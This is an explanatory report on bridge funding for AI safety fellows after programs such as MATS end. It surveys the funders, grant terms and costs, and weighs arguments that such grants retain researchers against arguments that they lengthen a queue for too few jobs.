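# Bridge funding for AI safety fellows between a program's end and a job

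## The gap after a fellowship and the grants that cover it

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a paid and mentored research program that lasts about three months. The pay stops when the fellowship ends, and a job in the field may still be months away. A bridge grant covers a former fellow's living costs while they finish a paper, apply for jobs or change direction. Funders use various names for it, such as stipend, extension funding or career transition grant.

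For years, much of this money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy. The LTFF made small grants from 2017 on, many to individuals. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a far larger grantmaker. The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, now pays for its own follow-on period, and BlueDot Impact, a UK organization that also runs AI safety courses, now makes large grants to people moving into the field.

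### What the fellowships pay for, and when they stop

MATS matches fellows with mentors from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Its autumn 2026 program ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month, covered housing, meals and travel, and added $8,000 a month for compute, the processing power for experiments on AI models.

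About two weeks after the main program, some MATS fellows begin an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, with the same compute budget. In its call for applications, MATS wrote that over 80% of fellows get an extension, but on its program page it gives the figure as roughly 80% of those who applied for one. If the program page is right, the fellows who leave after ten weeks include those who never applied as well as the roughly one-fifth of applicants MATS turned down, so more leave than the call suggests.

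ERA runs a similar program in Cambridge, England. Its next cohort also lasts ten weeks, from 18 January to 26 March 2027. Fellows receive a £10,000 stipend, visa support, travel and meals during working hours, and ERA's website also lists lodging. The top fellows can move into full-time funded positions of six months or more through ERA's Research Scholars programme, while the rest have to find their next source of income on their own.

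Ten weeks is short for research. Almost all the fellows in the spring 2024 MATS extension stayed to continue their projects, and they generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, set its 2024 deadline for 22 May, seven weeks after that extension began. A fellow aiming for that deadline with no money beyond the main program would have had to run the last experiments and write the paper unpaid.

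An unfinished paper then slows the job search, since a paper is much of what a new researcher can show an employer. Near the end of the 2024 extension, 16 fellows answered a survey about their plans. Most worried about experience requirements, such as the three to five years of engineering work they believed leading AI companies wanted, and some were unsure whether to wait for particular openings. Even fellows whom an employer wants must get through its selection process and wait for a start date.

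Visa limits leave fellows working abroad even less time. Non-citizens can typically visit the US for only about three months, while visitors to London can do independent research for up to six. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visas for its Berkeley program but offers no visa support for London. A foreign fellow may therefore have to leave the country where most of the employers are before interviews start.

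### Who has paid for the gap

MATS did not pay fellows in its 2024 extension. To get in, a fellow needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that outside reviewers rated highly, and independent funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Fellows had a few weeks to persuade both MATS and a funder. Fifty applied and 36 got places in the extension, which ran from April through July.

Fellows could plausibly ask the LTFF for bridge funding, though its grants had become harder to get. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that from January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to answer. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. About 45% of the fund's 2022 money came from Open Philanthropy, and the managers wanted to reduce that dependence. Over the next 11 months the acceptance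 rate fell to 19%, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. The fund had raised its bar several times as it ran short of cash, and the bar was highest around September 2023.

The same report lists individual grants by purpose and amount, which makes bridge grants easy to recognize. In February 2024 the fund awarded $22,395, or about $4,500 a month, to someone who had finished MATS and wanted five months to keep learning mechanistic interpretability (the study of a neural network's inner workings) and continue open projects. In March it awarded $34,100, or about $8,500 a month, for a four-month MATS extension to study whether language models can recognize their own output and what that would mean for safety.

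Grant amounts vary widely even among people in the same program. For the extension that began in April 2024, Zhang and colleagues list one four-month grant of $15,075 and one six-month grant of $60,000. In the 2023 report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund managers, described a rule of thumb that set stipends at industry pay minus 30%, with self-employed people getting 20% to 40% more to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. He already had doubts about the rule because funding had shrunk after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Timing was also a problem, as several of the extension grants date from April 2024, the month the extension started.

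In 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried going back to fixed rounds. The deadline for the first was 15 February, and the fund promised an answer by 31 March and most of the money by 30 April. Someone whose fellowship ended in the first week of a round like that could wait ten weeks or more for any money.

By 2026 MATS was paying extension stipends itself, which removed the main reason its fellows had needed the LTFF. MATS now chooses the fellows, sets the rate and pays the stipend. The extension has also grown from 4 months to between 6 and 12, but fellows can still face a gap when it ends. A fellow who began an extension in December 2026 will finish it between June and December 2027, ideally with a better record, and will still need to have a job lined up.

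The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, counted more than 820 LTFF grants worth just under $35 million in total, or roughly $42,000 each on average. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explained that few others made AI safety grants when the fund started, but several funders now run high-volume programs, including for career transitions. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking leaves people enough contact with research to develop good judgment about it.

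Parikh's remaining reason was that the fund sat inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for a charity, and over time Parikh had begun to shape decisions around what CEA could comfortably process. This problem bears directly on bridge grants, which pay one person's living costs with no institution in between.

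About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds.

The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, accepts applications from individuals at any time. Its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, and it supports training for researchers, among other things. Its main aim, though, is to help founders get started. In the launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field already has plenty of programs for developing people and too few organizations to employ them. A fellow with a new project fits that aim better than a fellow who needs four months' rent while applying for jobs. EA Funds promised quick answers but didn't specify a number of weeks, and it warned that responses would be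 slower in the first few months. The first report on actual response times is due before the end of 2026.

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs, distributes funders' money and has no budget of its own. Evaluators rank the applications, and the funders decide whose rankings to follow. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. An individual's application has four sections: the work, the use of the money, the people involved, and the logistics. If the work qualifies as charitable, Lightcone Commons provides fiscal sponsorship, which means that a charity receives the money and passes it on. Some funders on the platform can give only to charitable work, and research toward a paper is more likely to qualify than a job search.

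Its timetable suits people who plan ahead. The first round closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October and money within a month after that. Later applicants were to hear by about 23 January 2027. The platform also lets chosen individuals make grants on the spot from a budget provided by a funder, though it expected few such grants in the first round. It aims eventually to give most successful applicants at least part of their money within one to two weeks.

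### How a grant works, from application to final report

Two standing programs remain for a fellow who wants funding for living costs and isn't founding an organization. Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding (CDTF) is open to people at any career stage. BlueDot's Career Transition Grant supports a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity. The terms below come from Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* and BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*.

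| | CDTF | Career Transition Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No stated range; the applicant proposes a budget | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Application | Proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each, half-page budget, CV, transcript | About 45 minutes: recent work, samples, milestones, case for impact, simple budget |
| Decision | Within six weeks, as a target | About two weeks |
| Degrees | Eligible | Generally not eligible |
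| Work alongside the grant | Grantee must report any other income | No full-time or part-time role |
| Reporting | Other income; changes of enrollment | Weekly updates, regular check-ins, a final report |
| If a job arrives early | Funder may change the amount or the period | Grantee returns what is left |

BlueDot staff first decide whether another kind of grant would fit an application better. They then review the evidence, sometimes asking a follow-up question, consulting an outside expert or calling a reference, and they interview some applicants. Coefficient Giving may consult outside advisers and may hold a short video interview. It will also try to decide faster if an applicant explains the urgency on the form, which could help anyone whose stipend is about to run out.

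Both funders want a credible path from the proposed work to lower catastrophic risk, and neither expects the plan to stay the same. They differ on how much an applicant must need the money. Coefficient Giving looks for applicants who cannot find enough funding elsewhere, and it may turn down a promising person who has equivalent support. BlueDot asks what the money would change, and an earlier start or a more ambitious plan can be enough, even if the applicant could make the move without a grant. A fellow with savings might therefore meet BlueDot's standard but struggle to meet Coefficient Giving's. But BlueDot puts more weight on a record of recent action, which a fellow who has just finished ten weeks of research should be able to show.

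One of Coefficient Giving's examples of plans it would consider is close to pure bridge funding, with an experienced consultant spending three months exploring options and applying for relevant jobs. BlueDot puts more emphasis on output. It asks for milestones at the start and a weekly note on what the grantee has produced and learned and how the plan has changed. In check-ins, the grantee and a BlueDot contact decide whether to continue, change or narrow the work. Fellows whose program gave them a research manager and weekly mentor meetings may welcome this structure.

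Once BlueDot approves a grant, it agrees the amount, the duration and any milestones, and then arranges payment. The agreement explicitly rules out any employment, worker or contractor relationship, so the grantee has to work out the tax alone and has no employer to pay for insurance or sponsor a visa. Habryka's 20% to 40% supplement was meant to cover these costs, and a sensible budget will include them.

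A fellow's location also limits which grants are available. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, and Lightcone Commons has found it close to impossible to send money to India and Russia. Coefficient Giving's CDTF accepts applicants from any country, so it may be the only one of the three still available to an Indian fellow who goes home when a US visa expires.

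How a funder treats other income affects how a grantee looks for work. A CDTF grantee who takes a part-time contract must report it, and Coefficient Giving may reduce or shorten the grant. BlueDot does not allow part-time roles. If a grantee takes a full-time job, BlueDot takes back the unspent money, so the grantee doesn't repay what they have already spent but gets no bonus for finding work quickly.

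In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate CDTF applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, but would make the final decisions itself. The notice is still on the program's page, with no update on whether the joint review has ended. While it lasts, someone who applies to both CDTF and BlueDot may not get two fully independent opinions.

### What a bridge costs

At the MATS extension rate of $7,680 a month, a six-month bridge costs $46,080. If a fellow gets a BlueDot grant of that size and starts a job after four months, they will have spent $30,720 and return the remaining $15,360. A two-month bridge at the same rate would cost $15,360, which is below the $20,000 minimum for that grant. It would fit BlueDot's Rapid Grants, which go up to $20,000 and can also cover living costs.

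These sums don't include compute. A six-month MATS extension includes up to $48,000 of compute, slightly more than the stipend. A fellow who leaves with unfinished experiments and a grant that covers only living costs has time to finish them but may not have the compute to run them.

Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $6,725,013 in career development and transition grants for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in Career Transition Grants across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, which would cover eight months at the MATS rate. It has also awarded $4.3 million in Rapid Grants across 1,359 grants, according to BlueDot's *Grants*, or about $3,200 each, and many of those pay for projects and events.

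None of these figures isolates bridge grants, so total spending on them is unknown. CDTF money also pays for master's degrees, doctorates and law school, and both programs support mid-career people who have never done a fellowship. In the LTFF's list of grants from 2023 and 2024, 13 entries describe an extension or continuation of work begun at MATS. They total about $410,000, which is a rough floor for that fund's spending on bridges. The fund paid out $5.4 million in the 11 months to March 2024, so even at a funder known for backing individuals, recognizable MATS bridges made up less than a tenth of the money.

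## The case that bridge grants keep researchers in the field

Bridge grants seem to take only a small share of funders' money, but their supporters think they do a lot to keep researchers in the field. They argue that a fellowship usually ends before the fellow has published anything an employer can judge. A fellow without savings can't wait for the paper to come out, so if money comes late, they take a safer job or start a PhD. A fellow who stays may contribute for the rest of a career, and a few months of living costs would be a low price for that. MATS, EA Funds and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving have each made part of this case.

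### Ten weeks and no paper yet

MATS surveyed the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 program at the start and end about the obstacles they faced to a career in AI safety. Fifty-six completed the final survey. Fellows reported fewer obstacles by the end, with the biggest improvements in finding mentors and collaborators, experience with a particular research agenda, and writing grant proposals. But funding had become more of an obstacle, and over 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle.

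The rise in funding worries isn't surprising, since the stipend was about to stop when the program ended in mid-March 2024, and the LTFF had rejected about four in five applications over the previous year.

Asked how strongly they believed each of these fellows should get support to continue, mentors gave an average rating of 8.1 out of 10. They judged 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated capable of a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, but only 41% capable of getting an offer from a safety team at an AI company. So at least a third of the fellows could, in their mentors' view, write such a paper but not get such an offer.

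The 2024 extension gives some idea of what fellows can produce with more time. MATS reported that about 75% of the 36 fellows released their research in some form, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. Its figures for peer review conflict. In the summary of its retrospective, MATS wrote that 57% of those who released something had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 15 people. Later in the retrospective, it wrote that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be about 20 people. The two surveys behind the retrospective drew 16 and 18 responses. If the publication figures come from those surveys, they cover about half the cohort, and fellows with a paper to report may have been more likely to respond.

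Even 15 conference papers would be a good result for four months' work. Many fellows told MATS that the extension is often the only time they produce work that outsiders can assess, and one, Sara Price, called it "the most valuable part of MATS". But a third of fellows produced less than they had aimed to, while a third met their goals and a third exceeded them.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the grants. MATS had picked these 36 from a larger group of applicants, and it kept giving them mentoring and research management. Many also had a desk among other researchers. A fellow working alone at home on the same money would probably publish less. The 14 applicants who weren't among the 36 would be the natural comparison, but the retrospective covers only the fellows who got in.

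### When the money comes late

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that applicants who can't get funding in time might choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good, because "people need to eat and keep the lights on." It offered this as a reason to answer quickly and gave no figures on how often it happens.

JJ Hepburn, who has written about trying to get AI safety funding, thinks certainty matters more than speed, because a delay past the promised date hurts applicants more than the total length of the wait. A fellow who knows the answer will take 90 days can look for a cheap room or a short contract, but one who expects it in 30 may turn down other work and run out of money in the fifth week if the decision is late.

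A fellow who starts a PhD may still stay in the field. Coefficient Giving pays for some doctorates, and at least two fellows in the 2024 extension had a PhD as their first choice. The field more clearly loses a fellow who takes an ordinary software job and stays there, which is a realistic alternative for some. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, 21% of fellows said that without MATS they would probably have been working at a technology company outside AI safety. Another 24% said they would probably have been doing independent research without a mentor, so a good number would have kept going with very little support.

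How much money people need also varies widely. Before that program, MATS asked former fellows the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come unpaid. Among the rest, the average was $3,486. MATS chose $4,800, which would have satisfied 85% of them, and used the savings to admit about 18 more people.

These answers only somewhat weaken the claim that fellows leave without a grant. Some of the former fellows had savings or a job to go back to, and MATS provided housing and food, which a bridge grant has to cover. MATS also pointed out that it could survey only people who had accepted its stipend, so the survey missed anyone who turned it down because it was too low. Working unpaid for ten weeks with a mentor is also much easier than job hunting unpaid for six months. Still, if a third of a cohort would work for free, a funder that can't tell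 who they are will pay some people to do what they would have done anyway.

Bryce Cai said a CDTF grant from Coefficient Giving "took a large weight off" his back, and he estimated that his move into the field would have come several months later without it. He had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. The grant was meant to cover his living costs for three to six months while he moved into technical AI safety research, and he planned to work through introductory projects. He dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship. He built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and got a full-time job there.

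Coefficient Giving chose this story for its own program page, so it is weak evidence about the typical recipient. Cai also came from a startup rather than a fellowship. His estimate is still useful because it is modest. He thinks he would have made the move anyway, so the grant sped up his move rather than keeping a researcher from leaving. That can still be worth funding. If a four-month grant at the MATS extension rate, $30,720, gets someone into full-time work three months sooner, the funder pays about $10,000 for each month gained.

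### What one more researcher is worth

Supporters put a much higher value on a person who would otherwise have left the field for good. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) makes the general argument for spending money and effort on bringing people into the field. Bergal co-wrote the LTFF's 2023 report and works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, BlueDot and university groups, among others.

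The argument is that if a researcher takes a little time from their own work and persuades an equally talented friend to make a career of such work, the researcher nearly doubles their lifetime impact, because the field gains a second career in exchange for a small part of the first. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and on how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded. Most of the post's evidence is about how easily people can be persuaded.

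A bridge grant comes later, after the fellow has chosen AI safety and a mentor has spent ten weeks on them, usually taking some time away from the mentor's own research. At current rates, a place at MATS costs up to about $30,000 in stipend and compute alone, roughly the price of a four-month bridge. That money is gone whether the fellow stays or leaves, so it isn't itself a reason to fund a bridge. The case for spending another $30,000 depends on how likely the fellow is to leave the field without it, and for how long.

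Bergal's main evidence is two surveys, from 2020 and 2023. The team asked a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. In an open-ended question, the team asked for the four most important influences. In 2023, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. Of the 329 people counted, 82 named a university group, 66 named the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, and 38 named effective altruism conferences.

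Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and that respondents may have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. The 2023 answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

A bigger problem is that the surveys barely measure bridge grants. Bergal's table of common influences includes items named by as few as five people, but it has no line for personal grants or the LTFF. Fourteen people named Open Philanthropy, seven named FTX's philanthropic fund, and six named MATS. Some of those who named the two funders may have had a grant in mind, but the table doesn't separate them out. The surveys also left out people who had tried the field and given up, the people bridge grants are supposed to keep. The surveys are decent evidence that programs help draw people in, but they offer almost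 no evidence on whether money after a program stops people leaving.

Bergal's team gave away over $150 million in 2025, many times what Open Philanthropy had been spending each year on career development and transition grants. The larger budget could be well justified even if the personal grants did very little.

Bergal also collected personal accounts, two of which involve grants to individuals. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research on the side during his PhD with an LTFF grant in 2022. He had worried about his finances and about giving up a stable career, but once he had the grant, he said, "there was no excuse anymore". He was also encouraged that someone thought he was worth the money. He then paused his PhD, joined MATS, and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. His grant wasn't a bridge grant, because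 it came before the fellowship, but a fellow deciding whether to carry on probably has much the same worries.

Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, received a career development grant from the same funder and did a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organization. He thinks he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that the grant and fellowship made him useful much sooner. Cai's account is similar. Bergal picked these people because their work seems valuable, so their stories can't show how often grants succeed. But even these success stories are mostly about people who entered the field sooner than they otherwise would have.

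Speed matters more if human researchers have little time left to contribute. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. Another asked whether people should do the work themselves instead of recruiting others if advanced AI may arrive soon. Bergal answered that short timelines count somewhat against working with high school students, but that many other people go from first interest to useful work in under a year. Former fellows should need less time than that. If AI systems overtake most newcomers, a bridge grant can no longer lead to decades of research, but a delay of several months takes up a larger share of the time a fellow has left to contribute.

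### Whether a few months is long enough

A reader may still doubt that a short grant can keep anyone in the field. On the online forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager, advised people not to quit a job on the promise of one year of money from Open Philanthropy, as the funder was called until late 2025. He wrote that career changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities and its concern for its reputation. He suggested negotiating for two or three years, or finding another funder to step in if the money stopped. Habryka had his own dispute with Open Philanthropy, which he said would no longer fund his organization. But anyone on a one-year grant has reason to worry about the second year, whatever the funder's politics.

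Mathieu Putz, then a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, replied that CDTF grants are one-off by default and that most recipients seem to know this. Most grants last less than a year, with PhDs as the main exception. When the program funds independent research, staff sometimes tell the recipient that a renewal is unlikely. Putz guessed that most recipients find paid positions in under a year.

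Putz had seen many of these cases, so the guess deserves some weight, but Putz gave no count of recipients or jobs. Putz also had the impression that most people don't reapply, but those people may have found jobs or may have given up.

Habryka agreed that short grants are often reasonable, but he still worried that people with little financial slack end up choosing jobs for the pay, and that the best of them predictably go to the big companies building more capable AI. If he is right, a grant that is too short could fail to keep researchers in AI safety, which is what its supporters want it to do.

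His advice fits some people better than others. An engineer who leaves a steady job for a six-month grant takes a real risk. A fellow whose stipend has just ended has no salary to give up, so six months of money is better than none. Fellows who have paused a PhD or have an offer from outside the field are closer to the engineer's position.

Longer grants also mean fewer grants. Two years at the MATS extension rate would cost $184,320, which is just within BlueDot's limit for a single Career Transition Grant and would also fund four six-month bridges. If Putz's guess is right, four short grants will probably do more good than one long one, though a fellow who needs most of a year to find a job would still run out of money after six months.

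## The case that bridge grants subsidize a queue for too few jobs

A bridge grant can lead to a job only if an employer has one to offer. Many people in AI safety think the field trains more researchers than its organizations can hire. If they are right, paying unsuccessful applicants to keep applying mostly makes the queue longer. A grantee who is hired takes a job that another fellow would have got, and the funder has paid for months of waiting.

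Few critics say that bridge grants themselves subsidize a queue for too few jobs, so the case against the grants rests mostly on arguments about the research pipeline in general. The most direct complaint about the grants comes from a former MATS fellow, who wrote on LessWrong that many people in the program got grants to continue their research and that relatively little seemed to have come of them, but who still wanted funders to make more. Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, criticizes the advice that sends experienced professionals into AI safety. Other critics complain that the field has too few organizations, or that its programs train too many researchers and too few managers.

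### More fellows than posts

In spring 2026, a group of organizers who had spent two years running AI safety talent programs counted about 20 research fellowships and expected them to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They estimated that the field already had a few thousand researchers. If that means 4,000, employers would have to expand their research staff by at least half in one year to hire every fellow. Not every fellow needs a job, since some return to a degree or a previous job, and some do more than one fellowship. But even half as many job seekers as fellows would be a lot for the field to absorb every year.

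The organizers think the field now gains less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. They also think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. They had a stake in this argument because they were launching a three-month residency for generalists, such as program managers and chiefs of staff. They object to what the field trains people to do, but they are willing to pay people between a program and a job. Selected residents can continue for another three months with a stipend, an office and housing, which is close to a bridge grant.

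Competition to get into the fellowships has grown too. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reported in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that applications to MATS had risen roughly 20-fold in three years. Anthropic alone has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship, so one more paper does less to set a fellow apart. If bridge grants helped every fellow finish a paper, employers might expect more papers.

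Fellows looking for research jobs face more competition than those applying for other roles. The organizers estimate that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract five or fewer among hundreds of applications. Raw application counts, such as the 670 that one organization reported for a single special projects post, exaggerate the competition because people apply for many posts and some submit applications written by AI.

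### Why money alone doesn't create posts

Paying organizations to hire more people may not shorten the queue much. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many technical organizations can't grow much even when they have the money. There are too few senior researchers, and each can supervise only a limited number of juniors before supervision gets worse. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and those people are usually experienced. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people but were held back by internal headcount limits.

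Readers of *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a LessWrong post by someone who had spent about seven months mostly applying for AI safety jobs and fellowships, disagreed about the same problem. One thought the field lacked money, while another thought money was plentiful but mentoring and careful vetting were scarce. The MATS interviews support the second reader, at least for technical research. The post advises people with a financial safety net to stop applying and offer free help to existing projects. A bridge grant could provide that safety net for a fellow without savings. The author also had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap room and board to people doing this kind of work.

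The interviews also suggest that fellows could easily use a bridge period badly. Employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and less to publications. A fellow who works alone for six months may finish a paper without meeting anyone new who can vouch for them. Employers did say that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can research independently or does well only under close supervision. More time would help, but mainly if an experienced researcher can watch the fellow work.

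AI may also reduce the number of junior posts. Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would catch, and someone has to rewrite it later. When they spoke to MATS, technical organizations still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. A fellow with those skills may get a job after a short bridge, but one who needs a year to acquire them may find fewer openings by then.

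MATS called its findings a synthesis of impressions, and the forecasts about AI are guesses. The claim that supervision is limited has better support, because managers were describing their own teams.

### Why people join the queue anyway

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay uses a simple model to explain why people keep trying when most will fail. A software engineer takes up to six months off to apply for AI safety jobs. The model, with its symbols changed here to plain letters, needs six numbers:

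- *p* is the chance that one application succeeds.
- *a* is the number of jobs the engineer can apply for in a year.
- *s* is how much better the new job is per year, in dollars, counting pay, donations and the value the engineer puts on the work's impact.
- *c* is the yearly cost of searching, including lost pay.
- *r* is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less.
- *L* is the longest the search can last, in years.

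Offers arrive at a rate of *a* × *p* a year, and a job that is better by *s* every year is worth *s* / *r* on the day it starts. The expected value of the attempt is then:

*V* = *D* × (*a* × *p* × *s* / *r* − *c*)

Here *D* is the expected length of the search after discounting, which equals (1 − e^(−(*r* + *ap*)*L*)) / (*r* + *ap*). Since *D* is always positive, the attempt is worth making whenever *p* is greater than (*c* × *r*) / (*a* × *s*). That threshold doesn't depend on *L*, so more time only increases the size of the expected gain or loss. A longer bridge doesn't make the attempt worthwhile for a fellow whose chance per application is too low, unless the fellow uses the time to raise that chance.

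MacKinlay's engineer loses $25,000 if a six-month attempt fails, so *c* is $50,000 a year. Suppose there are 24 suitable openings a year and the new job is better by $20,000 a year, which makes it worth $60,000 at a discount rate of one-third. The threshold is then about 3.5% per application, which gives roughly a 34% chance of an offer within six months. At that threshold, the engineer would break even on average despite failing about two times in three.

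A bridge grant moves the cost of the job search from the applicant to the funder. Six months at the MATS extension rate comes to $46,080, which is more than the engineer stands to lose. With the whole cost covered, searching is worthwhile for the engineer at almost any odds, and there is no financial reason to stop.

MacKinlay does think grants are useful as a test, and that someone who can't get one from a major funder should think twice about quitting a job. But the test only works if funders are selective. By one count, 81% of MATS alumni who applied for money for independent research got it from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, or got an equivalent contract with an AI company. For that group, a refusal would be informative, but a grant would be weak evidence that someone will find a job.

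To calculate what is best for the field, MacKinlay assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that employers hire the best applicants. An extra applicant then helps only by being better than someone who would otherwise get a job, and with each failed attempt the field loses whatever good the person would have done elsewhere, which for the engineer is $18,000 a year in donations. The field does best when the expected yearly gain from one more applicant has fallen to about that amount. But individuals who care about impact keep entering until the expected gain per application falls to their own cost, *c* × *r* / *a*, which is only about $690. Too many people can therefore apply even if each of them reasons correctly.

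Whether a pool has too many applicants depends on how much they differ. If the best are only moderately better than the rest, doubling the number of applicants halves the gain from adding one more. If a few are vastly better, the gain falls more slowly and a large pool is worth having. In one such case, MacKinlay estimated that the best pool size was about 30,000 applicants and that over 400,000 would enter. A revision changed these figures to about 11,600 and 178,000. Nobody has measured how much applicants differ, so MacKinlay's model can't show that the field has too many now. Even 11,600 is several times the yearly number of fellows.

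MacKinlay expects the problem to be milder for people early in their careers, because they give up less by trying. But the field pays directly for an attempt funded by a bridge grant, and $46,080 is far more than the engineer's donations over six months.

### Forty fellows waiting

The queue argument depends on employers having a fixed number of posts that they would fill even without the grants. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 fellows finish in a year, employers hire 60, and a funder pays the other 40 for six more months. At $46,080 each, the grants cost about $1.84 million and add 20 person-years of waiting. If employers have 60 posts again the next year and would fill them all anyway, every grantee who gets one displaces another candidate, and the grants add no hires.

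The result changes if some grantees fill posts that would otherwise stay empty or wouldn't exist. If five grantees become good enough for posts that employers couldn't fill, the funder has paid about $369,000 for each extra hire, before salaries. The same is true if one grantee starts an organization that creates five posts. With 20 extra hires, the cost per hire falls to about $92,000.

The grants could also improve the work employers get, even if the number of posts never changes. Suppose ten grantees beat weaker candidates to a job. To cover the cost of the grants, each would have to do work worth about $61,000 a year more than the displaced candidate's for three years. That is plausible if employers misjudged some good fellows after ten weeks, or if the fellows improved a lot during the bridge. If employers judge applicants perfectly, as MacKinlay assumes, the 40 they passed over were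 the weakest of the 100, and paying them to reapply will rarely lead to better hires.

Grantees who do useful research while they wait would also count as successes. By the lower of MATS's two counts, about 15 of the 36 fellows in its 2024 extension had work accepted at a conference. If grantees matched that rate, about 17 of the 40 would succeed, at a cost of about $110,000 per success. Fewer would probably succeed without the extension's mentors and selection, and if one in ten did, each success would cost about $461,000.

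These benefits can overlap, so a funder shouldn't expect any one of them to justify the whole $1.84 million. If the 40 fellows would have kept applying without the money, living on savings, then the grants don't add to the waiting. They make the wait easier, but the field gains little unless the fellows use the time better than they would have otherwise.

### Funding organizations instead

The same money could go to people who might create jobs. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the argument that organizations are scarcer than people, and it expects the shortage of organizations to matter more as donations grow. It cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the money people intend to give away. The field can't use much of that without organizations that can hire people and run projects.

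EA Funds accepts that good founders are hard to find, but it thinks more people would try if trying were easier. Founders usually face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead. EA Funds believes that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small.

A funder could make 73 of these grants for $1.84 million. If one in 20 led to an organization with ten staff, each job would have cost about $50,000 in first grants, much less than in most versions of the queue example. That success rate is invented, though, and EA Funds expects most of its grants to return little or nothing. The new organizations would also need far more money later to pay their staff.

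New organizations would need experienced people too. A senior researcher who leaves to start one can no longer supervise juniors at the old one, so the number of jobs across the field may grow more slowly than the number of organizations. Inexperienced founders carry other risks. One critic on LessWrong expects that many young people encouraged to start AI safety organizations would end up selling training environments to large AI companies, with little benefit for safety.

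A funder can sometimes support founders and fellows with the same grant, because a fellow could use a bridge grant to run a pilot. Six months at the MATS rate costs less than two of EA Funds' $25,000 grants.

### Empty posts and independent work

Supporters of bridge grants can reply that jobs go unfilled despite the supposed queue. Organizations receive hundreds of applications and still leave posts open for months, partly because some would rather have a vacancy than hire the wrong person. One experienced professional went through an eight-month, eight-stage hiring process for a role managing a small team. A six-month bridge grant would have run out before the decision. When a post stays open that long, another suitable candidate can lead to an extra hire, or at least an earlier one.

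However, the organizers who counted the fellowships reported that the worst shortages are outside research, where employers struggle to find generalists, founders, communications staff and senior operations people. Another round of experiments does little to prepare a fellow for those jobs. Organizing a conference or running a small training program during the bridge might help much more, and would also give the fellow something to show an employer.

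In interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety or had recently done so, seven described reaching a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Supporters of bridge grants would say the field lost people it needed, while critics would say fewer people were left competing for too few jobs. It is hard to say who is right without knowing how good the seven were. Coefficient Giving's bridge grants are one-off by default, as Putz explained, so a fellow can't wait on them indefinitely.

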